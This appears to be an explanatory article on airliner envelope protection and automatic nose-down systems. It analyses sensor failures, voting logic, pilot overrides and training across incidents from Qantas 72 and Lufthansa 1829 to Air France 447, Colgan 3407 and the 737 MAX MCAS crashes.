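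The captain noticed that the automatic trim had stopped working, and the crew took this to mean that the aircraft was in direct law, when it was in alternate law. He flew the rest of the way by hand on the standby instruments, with automatic thrust off. Apart from the trim, the aircraft handled normally.

The crew also called Qantas's maintenance staff by satellite phone, who noticed that the fault messages had air data unit 1 in common but recommended switching off a flight control computer. This did not stop the warnings. The captain descended in wide turns in case the nose dropped again. The crew checked the flight controls above 10,000 feet and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 47 minutes after the second pitch-down.

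Their distrust extended beyond the one faulty air data unit, although the other two worked properly throughout. But the pilots had no way to know that, and caution had little downside in an aircraft that flew well by hand. They were also right to expect another pitch-down, because the function that had supplied 6 of the 10 degrees of elevator still worked in alternate law when the aircraft was above Mach 0.65 with its flaps and landing gear up.

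The design was acceptable under the certification rules. A failure that seriously injures a small proportion of the occupants counts as hazardous, and the rules allow it less than once in 10 million flight hours. Qantas 72 was the only pitch-down of its kind in 28 million flight hours. The ATSB also considered a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the protection activates only after two seconds of high angle of attack, but the computers reject a sensor that is wrong for one second. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude after a false activation, even when the pilots did nothing.

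Airbus nevertheless rewrote the algorithm. Its peer reviews, safety assessment and tests in 1991 and 1992 had all missed the flaw.

### Two frozen sensors outvote a working one

While developing the A330, Airbus had identified another way for false data to get through. If two sensors gave the same wrong angle, the computers would reject the correct one. Airbus judged it extremely improbable that two sensors would fail simultaneously, which in certification terms means less than once in a billion flight hours.

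That judgement is sound only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on about three flights in 10 billion. But the sensors on one aircraft are exposed to the same rain and cold air, so if one freezes, another may well freeze too.

Two angle-of-attack sensors froze on Lufthansa 1829, an A321 that left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 people aboard. The aircraft had spent the night at Bilbao and took off in rain. According to the interim report by Germany's accident investigator, BFU (2015), sensor 1's recorded angle stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after take-off, and sensor 2's stuck at 4.6 degrees about a minute later. Airbus's analysis has both freezing at about 4.5 degrees, as the aircraft passed 19,500 feet in air at −35°C. The angle of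 attack changes little in a steady climb, so two sensors that freeze a minute apart can easily give similar readings. The manufacturer later examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no damage, dirt or defect that would explain a blockage.

The frozen value was harmless at first, because 4.5 degrees was below the angle at which the protection starts. But the computers lower that threshold, and the maximum permitted angle, as the Mach number rises. They do this because shock waves form over the wing close to the speed of sound and can separate the airflow at a smaller angle of attack. Normally the actual angle falls as well, because a faster wing needs less of it to carry the same weight. On Lufthansa 1829 the measured angle stayed at 4.5 degrees while the threshold fell to that value.

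The crew saw a sign of this but could not interpret it. The commander noticed that the band on the speed scale marking the speeds at which the protection would act was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the climb from 800 to 500 feet per minute to let the aircraft accelerate. This would have been a sensible way to gain some margin if the sensors had been working, but because they were frozen, more speed lowered the protection's threshold further.

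At 0803:52, shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft was flying at Mach 0.675, and at that speed the protection's angle-of-attack threshold was 4.2 degrees and the maximum was 5.8. The measured angle was 0.3 degrees over the threshold. While the autopilot is on, the protection activates only when the angle is one degree over, so disengaging the autopilot activated the protection immediately.

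The co-pilot made a short stick input to lower the nose a little, and the nose kept dropping. He pulled back progressively over 15 seconds, up to three quarters of the stick's travel, but the pitch still went from 4.5 degrees nose-up to 3.5 degrees nose-down, and the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, he said that the aircraft was hardly responding. The commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose rose, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, having lost 4,000 feet.

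At 0804:54, during this recovery, the computers rejected the air data unit connected to the one working sensor. According to the BFU, they compared each sensor with the mean of all three. If two sensors are frozen at 4.5 degrees and the working one reads 1.5, the mean is 3.5, which is 2 degrees from the working sensor and 1 degree from each frozen one. Whatever the true angle, the working sensor is twice as far from the mean as the frozen ones, so it reaches the rejection limit first. A comparison with the median would have given the same result.

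### Almost an hour of back-stick

When the protection is active, a centred stick commands the threshold angle and full back-stick commands the maximum. The computers move the elevator until the measured angle matches the command. A frozen measurement never changes, so the aircraft can fly steadily only if the pilot happens to command the frozen value. Roughly, that requires:

stick position = (frozen angle − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

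where 0 is centred and 1 is fully back. This assumes that the commanded angle rises evenly with stick movement, and it leaves out the rest of the control law. At Mach 0.675 the formula gives 0.3/1.6, or about a fifth of the stick's travel. In level flight at 27,000 feet the aircraft was doing Mach 0.79, and the commander had to hold the stick about two thirds back. That would fit a threshold roughly 0.8 degrees lower, if the gap between threshold and maximum stayed the same.

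The crew therefore had about a third of the stick's travel left. If the aircraft had flown fast enough for the maximum angle of attack to fall below 4.5 degrees, even full back-stick would have commanded less than the frozen value, and the nose would have kept dropping. Airbus warned operators of this possibility a month later.

The commander could not trim the load away, because the protection also stops the trim from moving further nose-up than its position at activation. He had to keep pulling while the crew looked for the cause. They confirmed the airspeed by checking it against the expected pitch and power, and found no checklist that matched their situation. They reset two other flight computers, one after the other, without effect.

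The aircraft had automatically sent the three angle-of-attack values to Lufthansa's technicians at 0811. The crew began exchanging text messages with the technicians at 0824, and at 0831 described the constant pull and the missing trim. The technicians suggested looking up the angle-of-attack values and, if necessary, switching off air data unit 3. At 0836 the crew switched off unit 3, which was the one with the working sensor, saw no change and switched it back on.

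At 0852 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. They suggested switching off both units, which they said would put the aircraft into alternate law. Five minutes later they wrote that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched it off at 0859, 54 minutes after levelling off. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so only unit 1 remained and the aircraft dropped to alternate law. The protection stopped, the commander could let go of the stick, and the autopilot and automatic trim worked again. The crew spent the rest of the flight getting used to the aircraft in this state and landed at Munich 50 minutes later.

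### The procedure that already existed

Some A320-family crews had instructions for this failure from December 2012. Airbus' *Temporary Revision TR286 issue 1.0 AOA Blocked* (2012) is a flight manual page that accompanied an emergency directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its instructions are to keep one air data unit on and turn off the other two if the nose drops unmanageably despite continuous full back-stick.

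The page also describes earlier signs, such as the protection band moving by more than 30 knots during a turn or a change of pitch with the autopilot on. The crew should then turn off two units before the protection acts, and should not increase speed. The Lufthansa commander saw much the same sign, but his co-pilot let the aircraft accelerate.

But the 2012 procedure applied only to aircraft with one of two listed modifications. The Lufthansa crew did not find a suitable checklist, which suggests that their aircraft had neither. This restriction made sense if particular equipment was making the sensors freeze, but any aircraft with the same voting logic was at risk if two sensors froze for another reason.

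On 8 December 2014, Airbus sent a similar procedure to every operator of the A320 family, and EASA made it mandatory the next day. Both did the same for the A330 and A340. Airbus described the procedure as provisional while it worked on a permanent solution. The BFU was meanwhile collecting airlines' data on how often sensors stick in flight, but the airlines had used different methods, and the BFU did not yet have a reliable rate.

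### What made an override possible

The Qantas pilots had no usable override once the nose began to drop. They could have switched off an air data unit, but nobody can recognise that a protection is acting on false data and find the right switch within 1.8 seconds. They had a realistic chance to act only in the two minutes before the first pitch-down or in the gap before the second. Switching off the air data half of unit 1 should have stopped the false angle-of-attack spikes from reaching the flight control computers. However, the display showed a fault only in the other half, which measures attitude and position, and the displayed instruction was to change the source of the captain's attitude display.

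Qantas 72 is good evidence for the soft limits that Rogers preferred. The captain pulled back immediately, without any diagnosis, and could have begun to counter the elevator then if a harder pull had overridden the limits. This would probably not have prevented all the injuries, since the first jolt came before any pilot could react.

On Lufthansa 1829 the pilots kept some authority over pitch, which gave them time to find the override. They also had plenty of altitude, and technicians on the ground could see the sensor values. Even so, the pilots took most of an hour to find the override and switched off the wrong unit in the process. The initial loss of 4,000 feet would have been fatal close to the ground.

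The procedure Airbus issued afterwards is much faster because the pilots do not have to work out which sensors are wrong. Turning off any two air data units takes the aircraft out of normal law. But the pilots then lose angle-of-attack protection for the rest of the flight, and the unit they keep may have a frozen sensor, as it did on Lufthansa 1829. The stall warning may then be unreliable too. An aircraft with frozen sensors can also be heading for a real stall, as happened to XL Airways 888T, where the same kind of sensor failure kept the protection from acting when the crew needed it.

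### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

A more recent pitch-down on an A320 had a different origin. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details are from the NTSB's January 2026 account, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

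The autopilot was flying and stayed engaged, so no protection overruled a pilot. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice based on preliminary American information, records that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026) quotes JetBlue's fault report, which identifies ELAC 2 as the cause.

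On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In an alert to airlines, also quoted by AeroInside, Airbus traced the weakness to one type of ELAC running software version L104. A high-energy particle can alter data when it strikes a computer chip. The ATSB had considered such a strike as a possible trigger for the fault in the Qantas 72 unit. It found too little evidence to decide, but described the effect as an ongoing risk for airborne equipment.

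EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) came out the same day. It required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Envelope protection is meant to prevent such overloads, among other dangers, but here the computers that provide it could cause one.

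Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. For most of them the fix was quick and, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, essentially reversed a recent software update, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register but estimates that only about 550 might need the change, at three hours' work each.

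The cause is still uncertain, despite the size of the recall. The NTSB's account cites a preliminary Airbus assessment that raised the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, and it does not mention radiation. Investigators sent the computers to Thales, their manufacturer, for examination in France. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, still called the ELAC malfunction a possible contributing factor.

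Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. Their lawyers note that the French notice gives a computer switchover, not solar radiation, as the likely cause, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The two explanations are compatible, because radiation could have corrupted data in one ELAC and so caused the switch to the other. But investigators have not yet publicly established whether radiation struck the computer on this flight, or why the elevator could move for several seconds before the autopilot brought the nose back up.

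## When the protection drops out: XL Airways 888T and Air France 447

Two other Airbus crews stalled their aircraft because they did not have the protection that the Lufthansa 1829 crew fought for almost an hour and could not switch off. XL Airways 888T, an A320, crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people aboard. Its pilots had slowed down to demonstrate the stall protection, which frozen sensors had disabled. Air France 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing 228 people. Its computers had switched off the protection, and the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up.

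Both accidents suggest that pilots can come to rely on a protection or lose the skill of flying without it. The evidence for reliance is much stronger for XL Airways 888T than for Air France 447.

### A demonstration at 3,000 feet

XL Airways Germany was returning the A320 to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease, and the contract required a flight to check the aircraft's systems. Two XL pilots flew while an Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit took them through a list of checks. Air New Zealand had based the list on a manual that Airbus test crews use. The XL pilots had no training for such flights, and the Air New Zealand pilot had prepared with two simulator sessions.

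The Flight Safety Foundation describes how the low-speed check should go. First, a test engineer briefs the pilots on the speeds to expect, and they agree how to stop the test if the protection does not work. With flaps and wheels down, the pilot sets the engines to idle and lets the aircraft slow by about one knot per second. When the angle of attack reaches the protection's threshold, the automatic trim should stop. If the pilot keeps pulling, the engines should go to full thrust automatically. Holding the stick fully back should then keep the aircraft just short of a stall.

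The official account is BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), which the pilot and writer James Albright quotes at length. The Airbus manual puts this check at 14,000 feet, and the Air New Zealand pilot told the crew so during the flight. But an air traffic controller had refused their first manoeuvre because the flight plan did not mention any manoeuvres, and the crew improvised from then on. On the approach, the captain suggested postponing or skipping the check, but after the aircraft came out below the clouds, he began it at about 4,000 feet. When he asked what speeds to expect, the Air New Zealand pilot told him just to slow down until the automatic thrust came on, so they had no agreed speed at which to abandon the check.

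### Why nothing stopped the stall

Three days earlier, someone had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at 32,000 feet, leaving both stuck at about 4 degrees. As on Lufthansa 1829, the flight computers rejected the working sensor because the two frozen ones agreed, but here the error blocked the protection instead of triggering it. At low speed with landing flaps, the protection's threshold was far above 4 degrees, so it could not activate however slowly the aircraft flew.

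| Time (UTC) | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:44:44 | 123.5 kt | Lowest speed the crew could normally select |
| 15:44:58 | 107 kt | Minimum speed that the protection should have held |
| 15:45:05 | 99 kt | Stall warning; the captain selects full thrust |
| 15:45:15 | 100 kt | Change to direct law; stick fully forward |
| 15:45:20 | 138 kt | Wings nearly level; the captain stops pushing |
| 15:45:36 | Falling | Second stall warning, with the nose rising |
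| 15:45:44 | Below 40 kt | Nose 57° up at 3,788 feet |
| 15:46:07 | 263 kt | Recording ends at 340 feet |

The speed display was misleading too. In steady flight, lift equals weight, so the lift equation gives the speed at the maximum permitted angle of attack as:

V limit = V × √(C(α) / C(α max))

Here V is the current speed and C(α) is the lift coefficient at the current angle of attack. In a working system, C(α) grows as the aircraft slows, so the limit speed stays constant while the airspeed falls towards it. With α frozen, the limit is a fixed fraction of the current speed. BEA found that the limits displayed to the pilots were too low and moved in proportion to the airspeed, so they fell as the aircraft slowed.

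The missing protection also let the automatic trim keep running. This function moves the whole horizontal stabiliser so that the pilot does not have to hold the elevator deflected. In the 35 seconds before the stall warning, it moved the stabiliser from 4.4 degrees nose-up to its limit of 11.2 degrees.

The third sensor set off the stall warning. The captain responded as airlines then taught, with full thrust and forward stick. But the engines hang below the wing, so their thrust pushes the nose up. As the aircraft rolled from side to side, its airspeed readings diverged. The computers treated this as a failure of all three air data units and dropped to direct law, where the automatic trim does not work. Both main displays showed an instruction to trim by hand.

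For a few seconds the recovery seemed to work. Then, as the speed built up, the stabiliser and the engines together overpowered the elevator, even with the stick fully forward. The crew never turned the trim wheel, and they reduced thrust only briefly. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) write in *Hands across the sea* that the crew was "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protections, and waited for them "somewhat passively". The recorded actions support this. The pilots discussed what the protection would do, but they let the speed fall past 107 knots and waited another seven seconds, until the stall warning. BEA also lists heavy workload and probable fatigue, which may explain the poor planning, but it is hard to see why three experienced pilots would slow an aircraft to the stall at 3,000 feet unless they expected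 the software to catch it. However, they were trying to trigger the protection, which an ordinary airline crew never sets out to do.

### What the recorders show on Air France 447

Six months later, Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was resting and two copilots were flying. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) attributes the first failure to ice crystals, which probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

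The flight control computers switch to alternate law if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. They did so here and rejected the speed data. This was a sensible response to bad data, but it left the pilots without angle-of-attack protection at an altitude where the margin was thin. In cruise at Mach 0.8, an A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the stall warning threshold.

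The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 UTC. The copilot in the right seat, who had 807 hours on the type, took the controls. He moved the stick almost from stop to stop in roll and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, mentioned alternate law and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

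At 02:10:51 the stall warning started again and lasted 54 seconds. The copilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back on the sidestick. The automatic trim followed his inputs, moving the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and the stabiliser stayed there. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The captain returned at 02:11:42. Soon afterwards the aircraft was descending through 35,000 feet at roughly 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 02:14:28.

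The left display showed false speeds for 29 seconds and the right display for at most 61. If the pilots had held cruise pitch and thrust, the aircraft would probably have got through that minute safely.

The stall warning stopped just after the captain returned to the cockpit, although the stall was getting worse. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the vanes need enough airflow to line up properly. The designers wanted to prevent spurious warnings. But on Air France 447, lowering the nose brought the readings back and restarted the warning, while raising it could stop the warning again. At least twice, the copilot appears to have reacted to the returning warning by pulling back on the sidestick.

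This perverse feedback may well have kept the captain from recognising the stall, but it probably did not cause the accident. By the time it began, recovery was already doubtful, and the warning had sounded continuously for most of the previous minute.

### What the pilots may have believed

The recorders captured the pilots' words and control inputs, but not the speed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the copilot who was flying. Nobody survived. Any account of what the copilot believed is therefore an inference, including the idea that he relied on the protection.

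His first pull is fairly easy to understand. The blocked probes made the displays show a false altitude loss of about 300 feet, and the autopilot's sudden disconnection may have startled him. BEA finds it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. The possible reasons it gives include a preoccupation with keeping the wings level and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. They may not have taken it in, since an altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning became continuous. Or the pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He later said he had the impression of speed, and he pulled the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. The recordings support this explanation best, although he mentioned speed only 51 seconds after the continuous warning began. He may also have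 been following the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show where to point the nose. The bars had disappeared and come back, and now indicated a climb.

BEA also suggests that the pilot had not absorbed the change of control law and shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. Full thrust and back stick would have been safe in normal law. However, Lacagnina (2012), in *Sustained Stall*, points out that pilots typically learned to respond in much the same way to stall warnings at low altitude. The stick movements fit both explanations, and nothing the pilot said favours reliance on the protection over training.

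Other crews had also ignored stall warnings. BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise and found that almost all the crews who heard the warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. Two unusually weak pilots are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for Air France 447. The finding doesn't show that the other crews trusted the protection, because brief stall warnings can occur in turbulence without real danger, and pilots may learn to discount them.

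Lack of practice is better documented. Neither copilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised approaches to the stall in one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, when they knew the stall warning was coming.

### What the displays told each crew

The XL Airways crew got no notice that the protection was gone, because the computers had not detected the loss and kept the aircraft in normal law until after it had stalled. The only clue was a message to check the gross weight. It appeared when the weight the computers estimated from the angle of attack differed from the weight they calculated from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The crew did not notice the message, and if they had, they would still have had to work out for themselves that it might mean a frozen sensor.

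On Air France 447 the computers detected the loss of protection. The message about alternate law included the words "PROT LOST", and a red flag reading "SPD LIM" should have appeared beside the speed scale. But "PROT LOST" was vague, and partly wrong because the limit on load factor still worked. The crew got no message that the airspeeds disagreed, although the computers had detected it. The display also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the pilots to worry about flying too fast, and the markers for the lowest safe speeds had vanished.

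The controls also provided little warning. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while slowing down has to pull harder and harder. In this version of alternate law, a centred stick still commanded 1 g, so the aircraft could slow to a stall without the pilot pulling at all. Certification authorities had accepted this feature because the aircraft normally has envelope protection. That reason no longer applied once the protection was lost, and BEA thinks the missing cue may have helped to hide the approaching stall.

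Announcing the change of control law was therefore not enough. One of the copilots read the message out, but neither acted as though the aircraft could stall. A warning that the aircraft was no longer protected from stalling would have required less interpretation, though they might have missed that too amid the other alerts.

### Warnings and practice

After the XL Airways accident, BEA asked EASA to study better warnings of control law changes, or better training in recognising those changes and their immediate consequences. SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reproduces the recommendation. The report came out in September 2010, 15 months after Air France 447 crashed.

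BEA made more specific proposals after the second accident. It asked EASA to consider requiring a dedicated warning when the computers detect this kind of fault, and a visual stall warning alongside the spoken one. It wanted the flight director to disappear, or show suitable commands, once the stall warning sounds. It also called for a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and asked EASA and the FAA to evaluate whether aircraft should have an angle-of-attack display.

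An angle-of-attack display might have helped on Air France 447, where the vanes were working. On XL Airways 888T, a gauge connected to a frozen sensor would have kept showing about 4 degrees as the nose rose past 18. An alert pilot might have found that odd, but one waiting for the protection to act could just as easily have been reassured. Only comparing the reading with an independent measurement, such as the aircraft's weight, could have exposed the fault.

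BEA recommended regular, compulsory practice in handling an approach to the stall by hand, including at high altitude, and exercises in every control law. The training records from Air France 447 support this. But practice also has to teach the right technique. The XL Airways captain recognised the stall warning at once and applied full thrust, as he had learned to do, which helped to push the nose out of his control. BEA therefore asked for changes to the stall exercises so that pilots learn to keep control of pitch. It also wanted training to include surprise, since both Air France copilots had practised failures they knew were coming. Researchers have since tested surprise training in simulators.

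## Pilots against automatic nose-down commands: Colgan Air 3407 and the 737 MAX

On both the Bombardier Q400, a twin-turboprop airliner, and the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilot's column moves the elevators through a largely mechanical linkage, so neither aircraft is fully fly-by-wire. This section includes them because each had a system that could push the nose down against the pilot, and their flight recorders show how hard and for how long the pilots pulled.

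Colgan Air 3407, a Q400, crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009. The aircraft was stalling, and the captain overpowered the system that was lowering the nose. On Lion Air 610 (29 October 2018) and Ethiopian Airlines 302 (10 March 2019), both 737 MAX 8s, a different automatic system lowered the nose because of a false sensor reading, and pulling back on the control column did not stop it. The three crashes killed 396 people.

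### The stick shaker and the stick pusher

The Q400's stall protection has two stages. When the angle of attack gets too high, the stick shaker starts and the autopilot disconnects. If the angle keeps rising, the stick pusher sets the elevator to 2 degrees nose-down. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) explains that this pusher acts once the wing has stalled. Many regional aircraft have pushers that act before the stall. The Q400's pusher normally keeps pushing until the angle of attack falls below the point where the shaker starts.

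The pusher is a soft limit. A pilot can overpower it by pulling with 80 pounds of force and then holding 66, or switch it off with a button on the panel below the windscreen. A Bombardier engineering manager testified that the force was high enough to make a pilot stop pulling, but low enough for a pilot to override the pusher if a fault activated it. The design therefore carries the risk that a pilot will override a correct activation.

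### Colgan Air 3407

The aircraft was approaching Buffalo at night in light to moderate icing, with the autopilot holding 2,300 feet and the engines near idle. The crew had set a switch that makes the stick shaker start at a speed about 15 knots higher, for use in icing. But they had planned to land at 118 knots, the right speed for a wing without ice, when the switch setting required 138. Neither pilot noticed the speed falling towards the warning threshold. The shaker started at 131 knots, when the aircraft was about 20 knots above its stall speed.

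| Time | Event | Captain's pull |
|---|---|---|
| 22:16:27 | Stick shaker; autopilot disconnects | 37 lb, starting within a second |
| 22:16:34 | Pusher activates, angle of attack about 18° | 41 lb |
| 22:16:40 | Pusher activates again, about 21° | 90 lb |
| 22:16:50 | Pusher activates a third time, about 22° | 160 lb |
| 22:16:54 | Recording ends | |

The first pull caused the stall. It raised the nose to about 18 degrees and the load factor to 1.4 g. FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400* gives a stall speed of 111 knots. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so it increased to about 131 knots, while the aircraft had slowed to 125 knots.

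The aircraft then rolled 45 degrees to the left and 105 degrees to the right. The captain had added power, but not full power. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which further reduced the wing's lift. The captain's 41-pound pull was only about half the force that should be needed to overpower the pusher, yet the column came back. The pusher stops working beyond certain limits of bank, pitch and load, and the steep roll may have exceeded one of them. The captain's last pull was much harder, with a force about equal to the weight of an adult man.

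The NTSB judged that the aircraft might have recovered in time if the captain had let the pusher lower the nose and then made the right control inputs. Colgan 3407 is therefore good evidence for hard limits. An Airbus in normal law would have prevented the captain's first pull from stalling the aircraft.

### Why pilots pull against a pusher

The NTSB concluded that the captain should have responded correctly without having to think, and that his actual response was consistent with startle and confusion. It inferred startle and confusion because he made none of the standard calls for a stall recovery and never silenced the autopilot's disconnect horn.

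Another explanation is that he thought the tail had stalled. Ice on the tailplane can make the nose drop suddenly, and the recovery is to pull back and reduce the flaps, which is what this crew did. Both pilots had seen a NASA training film about tail stalls. But none of the symptoms the film described, such as lighter controls and a sudden nose-down pitch, occurred before the shaker started. The captain also pulled within a second, which left little time to diagnose a tail stall.

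His training probably contributed. Colgan's pilots practised recovering at the first warning of a stall while flying by hand, and they knew the warning was coming. They had to lose as little height as possible, which rewarded holding the nose up. They had never practised with the autopilot disconnecting as the warning began.

Colgan also did not consistently show its Q400 pilots the pusher. One of its check airmen, who test other pilots, estimated that about 75% of those who saw it in the simulator tried to override it, which suggests that the captain's reaction was common. In 2004 the crew of Pinnacle Airlines 3701, a regional jet flight, also pulled back against a pusher that activated repeatedly.

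The captain had previously flown the Saab 340, whose crews check the pusher on the ground before the first flight of the day. Pilots tend to hold some pressure against the pusher during the check, and the NTSB thought this might teach them the wrong habit.

Startled pilots do not always pull back, however. After the accident, another Colgan crew approaching Burlington, Vermont, forgot the position of the same switch and set off the shaker. The captain pushed forward and applied full power, and the warning stopped in less than five seconds. The captain of flight 3407 also had a history of failed flight tests and weak instrument flying, so his response may not be typical.

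The NTSB recommended that every US airline with pusher-equipped aircraft let its pilots experience the pusher in a simulator. It also wanted pilots to practise surprise full stalls in which the autopilot disconnects.

### How MCAS moved the nose

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing countered this with changes to the aircraft's shape and a piece of software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, described the original version to the US Senate (Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*). It worked as follows:

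1. MCAS could activate only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted. It started when the angle of attack measured by a single sensor passed a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS did not compare them.
2. It moved the horizontal stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, over about nine seconds.
3. If the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
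4. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
5. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS started again from wherever the stabiliser then was.

The 2.5-degree limit therefore applied to each activation but not to the total. If a pilot reversed only part of each movement, the stabilizer trim would end up further nose-down every time.

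MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots could. On Ethiopian 302, one full activation moved it 2.5 units (degrees) in nine seconds, or about 0.28 units per second. On Lion Air 610, the captain once took eight seconds to move it back 1.6 units, or 0.2 units per second. At these rates, a pilot had to hold the switch for about 1.4 seconds to undo each second of MCAS.

Pulling the column had no effect on the stabiliser. On earlier 737s, pulling back against a nose-down trim movement trips a switch that stops the trim motor. But MCAS was meant to work as the wing neared a stall, when the pilot is likely to be pulling, so Boeing designed it to bypass that switch. The pull still moved the elevator, the smaller hinged surface behind the stabiliser, but the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, as on XL Airways 888T.

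On the 777, Boeing let pilots exceed any limit by pulling harder. MCAS departed from that principle, and few pilots had heard of the system before Lion Air 610. Pilots could disable MCAS for good with two cutout switches on the console between them, which disconnected the trim motor. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

### Three flights with a false angle of attack

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had the same fault on its previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, with a different crew. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and continued for the whole flight, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS activated several times, and each time they trimmed the nose back up.

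They then noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. According to Sumwalt, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light. Sumwalt does not mention him reporting the automatic trimming, which the next crew most needed to know about.

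On Lion Air 610, the first MCAS activation lasted 10 seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, MCAS activated again, and they trimmed back again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. They later retracted the flaps, so they may not have realised that extending them had kept MCAS off.

According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, MCAS then activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, and the crew trimmed the nose back up each time. The recorded stabiliser positions stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, so the captain's method of control was effective, although tiring. The first officer had already spent more than a minute looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and during these activations he was reading it aloud and answering air traffic control.

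At 23:30:48 UTC the captain asked the first officer to take over, but the timeline records no explanation of how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer said he had control at 23:30:54, and the recording ended a minute later. In that minute MCAS ran for about 24 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for only 10.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS | Stabiliser | First officer's response |
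|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 5.4 to 3.4 units | Trims up for 1 s |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | Down to 2.9 | Pulls with 65 lb, trims for 1 s and then 4 s |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | Down to 1.3 | Pulls with 82 lb, trims for 2 s |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | Down to 0.3 | Pulls with 93 lb, trims for 2 s |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ends | | |

The first officer relied mainly on the column, although the captain beside him had kept control with the trim switches.

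The Ethiopian crew knew more about MCAS. According to the NTSB, Boeing had given airlines information about it four months before their flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with it, but had not ordered formal training.

Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor read about 15. The NTSB believes something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigator, the EAIB, describes the next five minutes. The captain's stick shaker started. The crew tried three times to engage the autopilot, and after the third attempt it stayed on for about half a minute.

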